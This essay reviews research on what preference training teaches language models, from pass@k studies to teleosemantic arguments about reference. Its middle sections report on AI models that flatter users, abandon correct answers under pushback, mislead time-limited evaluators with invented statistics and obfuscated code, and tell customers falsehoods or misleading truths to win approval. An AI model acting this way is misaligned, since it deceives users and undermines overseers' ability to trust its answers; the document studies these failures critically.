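Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the Persona Selection Model, the idea that a base model can imitate many characters and later training picks out one. This could explain how a few verdicts affect many answers. If raters favour the answer a biologist would give about goldfish, the model may shift towards writing like a well-informed person. It may then give better answers about capitals too, using facts it had already learned from predicting text.

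A single fixed adjustment can't account for everything preference training does. For one choice between two tokens, *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as approximately a shift of the model's activity in one direction. But *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found that adding the same vector everywhere could not reproduce preference training on varied prompts, because the right change depends on the context. A fixed shift might be enough to make a model more polite, but to choose Canberra over Sydney in one answer and Wellington over Auckland in another, the model has to use the content of the question.

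### Many attempts at one problem

The sharpest version of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

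1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

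Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Luck does not explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

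*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems for which a small model's most probable answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly, on top of a much larger effect from better formatting.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can teach a model to solve problems outside the base model's range. It accepts that ordinary training often stays within that range, because a problem the model never solves provides no successful attempt to reinforce. Practising easier problems first, as in the six-step example, is one way a curriculum could get past this limit. The evidence would be a problem that the trained model can solve and the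 base model can't when both get the same large number of attempts.

These positions are compatible if the limit depends on how the training is done. Lambert expects that lighter post-training will only draw out existing ability, but that this limit won't apply to leading models, whose developers now use much more computation for reinforcement learning. Results from small open models in 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what the largest training runs can add.

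### From maths answers to human verdicts

Training on human preferences also needs good samples, since raters can't choose an answer they aren't shown. But comparing two answers is still informative when both are wrong. An automatic check scores two wrong proofs both zero, whereas a mathematician can say which came closer. If raters can recognize partial progress, their choices could lead a model towards answers it didn't give at first.

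With DPO, the answers that people compare may also come from other models, and the model being trained may be very unlikely to write the preferred one itself. Training on such an answer is closer to learning from a stronger model's solutions, which Yue and colleagues found can add ability. The selection view is therefore better supported when the model learns from judgments of its own answers.

Pass@k works poorly for factual questions and open-ended tasks. A program that named Australian cities at random would soon output "Canberra", but we wouldn't conclude that it knew the capital. For a story or a piece of advice, people may not agree on how to decide whether an attempt passed.

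### How to tell them apart

A better experiment would use facts that the base model can't have learned, such as the capitals of invented countries. Researchers would show raters the correct capitals, have them compare the model's answers about half of the countries, and then test the model on all of them. If the model improved only on the half that raters had judged, that would show that their judgments had taught it those capitals. Researchers could then repeat the training with well-known facts. If the model also became more accurate about well-known facts that no rater had judged, the knowledge must have come from text prediction, and preference training would have made the model use it.

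Researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same answers with randomly assigned verdicts, because extra training on answering questions might help by itself. They should also fit probes to the base model beforehand. If a probe can pick out the right answer when the model gives the wrong one, and preference training then corrects the model on questions outside the preference data, that is strong evidence of selection. If neither probes nor repeated attempts do better than chance before training, and the model answers correctly after training on the verdicts, teaching is the better explanation.

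Researchers can also control what the base model learns. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts a chosen character's reflections into the original training text, so that later training can have the chatbot adopt a character the model has already learned. The same technique could add some facts and leave others out. OLMo-3 would suit this, because its developers have released its training text and versions of the model from before and after preference training.

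## Where human preferences depart from content

Preference training makes answers more common when raters approve of them, whether it teaches the model new answers or selects among ones it could already give. Approval depends partly on content, as when a rater prefers the answer that names the right capital of Australia. It also depends on what the rater already believes, what the rater has time to check and how pleasant the answer is to read. A reward model must then predict approval from a limited number of judgments given without reasons. Each of these influences on approval can introduce errors, as can the reward model's predictions, and the remedies differ.

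### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants could say who wrote each of 15 famous poems, but if a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, they sometimes analysed it as Plath's. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a later experiment on seven model families, in which the models agreed with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average when the user said something like "I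 believe the answer is X".

To see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and the researchers used the labels to predict which answer raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

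A second test used 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually won, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. It shows what raters might face from a model that is very good at sounding right.

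A slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, at RLHF's optimum, agreement with a user's mistake becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than the correcting ones, where β sets how strongly training penalizes change. Suppose a model endorses a mistake in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer endorsement to correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With β = 1, RLHF raises the share of endorsements to 29%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to 97%.

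To measure how often reward models have such a gap, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more sycophantic about some things and less about others, as Sharma and colleagues also saw.

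The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring the share of endorsements back to 20%. But this requires knowing which of the user's claims are false. Penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right, and if the raters had reliably known which claims were false, the penalty would have been less necessary.

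Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will reward answers that agree with it. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings of this kind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed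 too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing before release, partly because some of the tests also measured approval. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI had changed several things at once and calls this explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

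### How much of it comes from preference training

Since 2023, many researchers have considered preference training the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The table averages the three models' scores.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
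|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues against it | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Nearly all the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest late increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions. It came after preference training, when the model trained on automatically checked answers that no person had rated.

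Raters may still have contributed to the sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning also came from stronger models that had been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have influenced the examples indirectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference data can have a similar effect, making a model more sycophantic even when the subjects are neutral, depending on which model wrote the answers.

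Part of the dispute comes from using one name for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. The researchers measured how much this sentence shifted the model's probabilities, because it can influence a very confident model without changing its answer. Every base model already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to someone unreliable. Text prediction could easily teach this, since writers also defer more to professors.

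In the other condition, the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did. The 68% in the table seems to conflict with this, possibly because Yang and colleagues' simulated users escalated to arguments and citations, which a base model may defer to as it does to the professor. Giving way to a bare "Are you sure?" seems to come from post-training, though not necessarily from the preference stage.

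Raters' bias toward agreement also varies a good deal between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human preferences, separating warranted from unwarranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right.

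On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. The Arena figure fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. But HH-RLHF's crowd workers also rated answers as if they had written the requests, and they favoured the more agreeable answer by only 3.4 points on the same kind of claim.

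### Convincing wrong answers

Raters who want the truth may not have time to find it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. People had three minutes to judge the answer, but the passage was roughly 5,000 tokens long and would take about 15 minutes to read. In a second task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

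The researchers trained the reading model with RLHF in two ways. One used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other used a reward model trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments with no time limit. There was too little human data for programming, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

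| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF made the answers hardly any more accurate. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task as before and spending slightly longer on the programs. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations to support wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt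 at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

These were small models, and three minutes is a harsh limit. But the middle row suggests that giving more time to the people who supply the training data is not enough by itself, since RLHF made the model about as misleading with their judgments as with Arena votes. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. The usual proposals for getting closer to that in practice give raters help, such as a second model that criticizes the first one's answer. Wen and colleagues note that few researchers have tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

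### Indifference to truth

A model can also mislead people about information it has been given. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that could see product features while the customer could see only the price. The researchers tested whether RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction would produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. The table shows how often the assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

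| What the assistant's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the experiment, so a customer who was told that the product had the feature could expect this to be true 73% of the time before RLHF. After RLHF, the figure was 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the statement gave the customer almost no information about the product. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to over 80%.

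Did the model lose track of the facts or just stop reporting them? Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is close to 1 for a model that claims the same thing whatever it believes. It is close to 0 for an honest model and also for a consistent liar, because the claims of both depend closely on their beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. This conclusion assumes that the model's multiple-choice answers reflect its beliefs, but those answers are outputs too, and RLHF could have changed how the model answers such questions.

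The assistants also paltered more, meaning they said true things to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risk. After RLHF, the estimated harm that each instance did to customers' purchases nearly doubled. Shopping was an extreme case, and across 100 other assistant roles, paltering and three other kinds of bullshit each increased by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

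In this case a fairly clear remedy, at least in principle, is to collect ratings after the purchase. Customers who were falsely told that the cheap television had the right features would give lower ratings once they had unpacked it. Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed training on simulated hindsight of this kind. This approach works only where the consequences appear soon enough and the customer can tell what caused them.

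### Pushing the score too far

Even if raters were always right, the reward model would only approximate their judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of the consequences. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the InstructGPT reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the InstructGPT one.

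Its score, which stood for true quality, went up and then down, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If one samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, true quality follows

d × (a − b × d)

and with reinforcement learning it follows

d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. True quality is then 1.25. With 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it would have slipped to 1.16.

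Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If half the variation in its scores were normally distributed noise unrelated to quality, only half of any gain in score would reflect real improvement. True quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. The decline must have another cause, such as especially large errors on the unusual answers that get the highest scores.

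Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had only about the same effect as stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that other settings might give a different result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well.

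Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons can help. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Optimizing a reward has diminishing returns because it resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of a thousand draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the results. It implies that when the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain from 10,000 comparisons would take 10,000⁴ comparisons, or ten million billion. It also suggests stopping once the KL divergence reaches about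 the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons that is 12.6, and going much further should bring little true gain.

Both studies used a large reward model as the standard of quality, so the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves was a decline in human approval, or a good approximation of it. Any difference between approval and truth is an additional error that the curves don't measure.

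### The missing reason

A rater's verdict records which answer is better but not why. Suppose that in every comparison one answer is true and the other false, and the true answer wins and is 100 words longer. If the reward is a weight for truth plus a weight for each extra 100 words, the true answer's reward is always higher by the sum of the two weights, so the data can determine only that sum. The table compares three reward models whose weights add up to 2.

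| Weight on truth | Weight on length | Loss on the comparisons | Predicted chance that a short true answer beats a false one 100 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 12% |

All three fit the comparisons equally well, even though the raters made no mistakes, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not separate them. If both weights start at zero and change at the same rate, training ends up in the middle row. A real network might do worse, because length is much easier to detect than truth. A few pairs with a short true answer and a long false one would solve the problem, but the developers would first have to suspect length, and then repeat the process for confidence, formatting and everything else that tends to go with good answers.

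This also happens outside toy examples. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on Stack Exchange votes learned to write longer answers of lower quality. They also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or wordy. In those cases, the error comes from both the raters and the reward model. In the study of DPO-like methods, smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, perhaps because length is only one of the available shortcuts.

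Agreement with the user can work in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, but the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. They recommend balancing the data with enough cases where the user is wrong.

The *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025), summarized in the forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, tests this kind of ambiguity with values and writing style. It gives models the choices of a user who, for example, always preferred kindness expressed formally to fairness expressed casually, then swaps the styles so that the kind option is casual and the fair one formal. A model that had learned that the user valued kindness should still choose the kind option. Across nine models, the choice matched the user's values only 30% of the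 time and otherwise followed the style. The models could identify the values correctly when the prompt said which option expressed which value.

Content and style explained the user's choices equally well, so the models did not exactly make an error. But the result suggests that a language model cannot be relied on to pick content as the explanation in such cases. The models learned from examples in the prompt, not from preference training, so the result does not show what RLHF would do with such data.

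Asking raters for more than a verdict would help. They could say which sentence was wrong, or score accuracy and clarity separately.

### Whose preferences

Most reward models combine many people's judgments into one score. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short answer to a certain medical question and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The reward model learns a gap of 0.4 in favour of the short answer. It would learn the same gap if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer six times in ten. In either case, if both answers started out equally likely, RLHF at β = 0.1 would give the short one 98% of the time. This does little harm when raters are nearly indifferent, but when they are split, 40% of people almost always get the answer they like less.

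Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's preferences. If one rater ranks three answers A > B > C, another ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same reward, as if nobody had a preference.

Even a single rater may be inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state can bias their judgments, and that the reward model can learn this bias just as it can learn a bias towards agreement.

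Who the raters are can also affect a model's style. A major provider of rating work shut down in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi (2026) treated this as a natural experiment in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*. The base versions of both models were about equally close to Nigerian and American English, judging by the word pairs they used. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also used fewer contractions after post-training, which fits the formal style that Nigerian speakers often use to show knowledge.

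Meta changed many other things between the two models, so this evidence is only suggestive. The measure also doesn't show whether the style came from raters' preferences or from example answers they wrote. If chatbots write a little like Nigerians, software that detects AI-written essays may unfairly flag Nigerian students' work more often.

Developers could record who gave each verdict and model groups of raters separately, or recruit panels that represent the public better. They could also tell the model about the individual user, so that people who want detail can have it, but this may also make the model agree with users more than it should. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with somebody else also increased it, while long neutral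 text slightly reduced it.

### What better raters would fix

A rater who knew every fact, was never in a hurry and cared only about truth would reject a false claim about a television and would not favor a wrong answer because it included invented statistics. Her verdicts would also reduce sycophancy, but if Yang and colleagues are right, much of it would remain unless those verdicts were strong enough to train out what the model had learned from text and example answers. More of her time would reduce over-optimization, but only at the slow rate that Aouad and colleagues describe.

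Even a well-informed rater would not solve the problem of length. If her comparisons always paired a long true answer with a short false one, her choices would fit a preference for length as well as a preference for truth, and the reward model could learn either. She would still have to pick a winner between two false answers. Equally well-informed people would disagree with her on questions of taste, and one pooled score would hide the disagreement. These problems come from the comparison format, and solving them takes different data, such as deliberately chosen pairs, reasons, separate scores or the identity of the rater.

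No choice of comparison pairs can fully separate what is true from what seems true to real raters, because what seems true to them will always predict their verdicts at least as well as what is true. More data from the same people makes a reward model better at predicting what seems true to them. Only raters who are harder to fool, or checks that do not depend on raters, narrow the gap between what seems true and what is true. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes that feedback connects a model's words to the world, because the feedback fits both the world and the raters' beliefs about it.

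## The argument that human feedback gives a model reference

To decide whether a model's internal states are about the world, about raters' beliefs or about neither, we need a theory of what makes a state about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories according to which a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about. They argue that feedback can give some of a model's states reference. There are good replies to several objections, but the argument assumes that raters reward answers for being true, and the evidence for that is mixed.

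### The frog and the fly

Teleological theories try to explain, usually in purely physical terms, how a mental state can be about something (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Godfrey-Smith (2006) writes in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* that the most popular way to do this has been to appeal to correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, and perhaps a brain state is about fire for a similar reason.

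A theory based on correlation alone leaves no room for error, and a state can be right about the world only if it could also be wrong. For example, certain cells in a frog's eye fire when something small and dark moves past, and the frog strikes with its tongue. The object is usually a fly, but it may be a pellet that somebody has flicked. If the cells' activity is about whatever sets it off, then it is about flies or pellets, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

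In teleosemantics, which began with work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s, what these cells represent depends on why frogs have them. The cells helped ancestral frogs catch flies, which, unlike pellets, fed the frogs and so helped them leave more offspring. The cells' function is therefore to detect flies, just as a heart's function is to pump blood, even though it also makes a thumping noise. A diseased heart still has its function but performs it badly. Likewise, when the cells fire at a pellet, they fail to do what they were selected to do, so they misrepresent the pellet as a fly.

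We can also use a behaviour's history to choose between descriptions that fit the same events. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams notes that frogs snap at little black flying things, but that the behaviour survived because those things were flies, or were nutritious. If they had been specks of ash, the frogs would have starved. We therefore ask which property of the target explains why the behaviour survived. This doesn't always give a single answer, since "fly" and "nutritious object" both explain it.

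Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to the listener when animals signal to each other. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the listener survive, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake.

### From feedback to reference

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

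1. People who write text have dealings with the world, so their text carries information about it. Training on that text gives a model internal states that carry some of the same information.
2. In preference training, raters favour true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is.
3. Training therefore strengthens or preserves some internal states because the information they carry about the world helps the model give true answers.
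4. A state that training has selected for carrying certain information has the function of carrying it.
5. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.
6. Some internal states of preference-trained models therefore refer to things in the world.

In support of the first step, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium. They learned about it from others, many of whom had learned about it the same way, yet their thoughts and statements are about uranium. A language model is one more link in this chain of testimony. Grindrod (2024) agrees in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that such a link is no different in kind from many of our own.

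Williams is more doubtful, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This seems a problem only for a single use of the word, since a large collection of writing about coconuts still carries plenty of information about what they are like. A better reason for caution is that a model depends completely on other people's contact with the world, whereas someone who has never seen uranium has at least handled other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their 2026 blog post that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case.

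Most of the objections concern the second step, where human feedback enters. The third step has a separate difficulty. As an earlier section described, the internal direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changes during post-training, and it is unclear whether the training kept that direction because it was useful or just left it alone.

A feature can gain a new function when selection maintains it for a new reason. Feathers probably appeared before the ancestors of birds could fly, but flight feathers now have the function of supporting flight because birds with bad ones leave fewer offspring. This explanation works only if some pressure would otherwise have removed or worn down the feature. In RLHF, the KL penalty tends to keep a model as it was, whether or not a particular state helps it give true answers. Researchers could damage such a state in a base model and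 then start preference training. If the training rebuilt the state, that would be good evidence that truthful feedback favours it.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 preprint distinguishes a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals that prediction serves. It argues that ultimate functions involving the world come mainly from RLHF. Raters were told to reward truthfulness, so the model acquired "the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements". The preprint calls models without RLHF "less obvious candidates" for such functions, but suggests that a few examples in a prompt might give them temporary ones, such as matching colour names to colour codes, which would disappear when the model finished its answer.

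A 2025 revision refers more broadly to preference fine-tuning and adds a second argument, that text prediction alone may be enough in limited domains. Coelho Mollo and Millière published a version in February 2026 whose abstract doesn't mention human feedback. They say there only that internal states need suitable causal links to the world and a history of selection for carrying information about it, and that language models can meet both conditions. But in their blog post on the published paper, they still call fine-tuning their most straightforward case and describe the argument from prediction as more tentative.

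The 2023 preprint's passage on RLHF gives the function to the model as a whole, while the 2026 abstract requires a history of selection for the internal states themselves. This change is less obvious but more important. The 2026 condition is harder to establish, but the argument needs it, because a model could have the function of giving true answers without any of its states being about uranium. Grindrod identifies the same difficulty. On a teleosemantic view, the model needs functions directed at particular things in the world, and representations of the world must help it fulfil them.

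Reference does not imply understanding in any of these versions of the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model's internal states to neurons in the visual cortex, which represent edges without knowing anything about them.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. There may be no difference as far as reference is concerned. A teleosemanticist can accept that something inside a furnace controller represents the temperature, so reference requires little on this theory. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use similar tools to make a bolder claim in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They ask whether patterns of activity in language models are mental states with truth conditions, and find strong evidence that these patterns represent the world.

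### If Poland moved its capital

Williams reaches a similar conclusion about feedback by a different argument. An internal map of countries and capitals can represent real countries and capitals only if the model's success depends on how well the map fits them, so we first need to define success. Williams again uses a historical definition, on which an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour, whether through natural selection, keeping an individual alive or learning from feedback. For a language model, the obvious place to look for this history is its training.

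Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a short while the news is not widely known, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, the model replies "Warsaw".

Whether "Warsaw" is a mistake depends on the task the model was trained to do. A base model is trained to predict text, and "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation. Text prediction never penalized a likely continuation for being false, so the base model has made no error by the standard of its training. In RLHF, raters marked down false answers because they were false. The task of a model trained this way therefore includes giving true answers, and "Warsaw" is a mistake by that standard.

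The table adds a possibility that the example leaves out, that the task is to give answers raters approve of.

| Answer | As a prediction of text | As an answer to the question | As a way to win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw", before the move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| "Warsaw", just after the move | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| "Kraków", just after the move | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

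Most raters wouldn't have heard the news either, so they would still approve "Warsaw", and the last column matches the first. The example shows that the true answer can differ from the likely text, but it doesn't show that RLHF trains a model to give true answers instead of approved ones, because before the move the raters who trained the model would have given the same verdicts in either case.

### Testing which map the model uses

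We can know a model's task without knowing how the model performs it. A base model might use an accurate representation of the world to predict text. For example, to continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it could identify the real capital and then choose a wrong one. Or it might rely only on which city names tend to appear with which country names.

Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether the model relies on the real relation between countries and their capitals or on patterns of word use. It needs cases where the two differ, such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with Canberra and Abuja. Researchers would find a layer of the network whose activity relates countries to cities. They would adjust that activity to fit the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust it to fit word use more closely,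 and compare how much each change improved the model's performance. Loosening the fit should worsen performance, most of all for the structure the model relies on.

The right measure of a model's performance depends on how it was trained. A base model improves when it produces more probable text, but Williams thinks a model trained with RLHF improves when it gives more answers that are true and appropriate.

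The closest study Williams found is a 2023 experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues on two text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. They then pushed that activity towards or away from the values the probes associated with the city's true location, and asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing it away made the models much less accurate, while pushing it towards those values made them only slightly more accurate.

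This shows that the models used something related to location, but it falls short of the proposed experiment in two ways. Neither model had been trained on human feedback, so on Williams's view the researchers should have measured whether the models' answers were probable, not whether they were true. The researchers also altered only the fit with real geography. Without a comparable change to the fit with word use, we can't tell which one the models depended on.

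Even the full experiment might be hard to interpret. If the altered layer largely determines which city the model names, adjusting it to fit real capitals will make the answers true more often, and adjusting it to fit word use will make them more probable. Each structure will therefore tend to score better on the measure that matches it. Williams accepts that the two measures could give different results. The result would be most informative if a structure scored better on the other measure, for example if a base model predicted text better when the layer fitted real capitals than when it fitted word use. That would be hard to explain unless the model used facts about capitals to predict text.

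### Approval instead of truth

The most serious objection is that preference training selects for approval. OpenAI told the raters whose feedback trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* puts the objection in teleosemantic terms, concluding that the internal states of base models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models can learn truths about the world only through the people who provide their text and feedback, and that those people can easily distort the truths.

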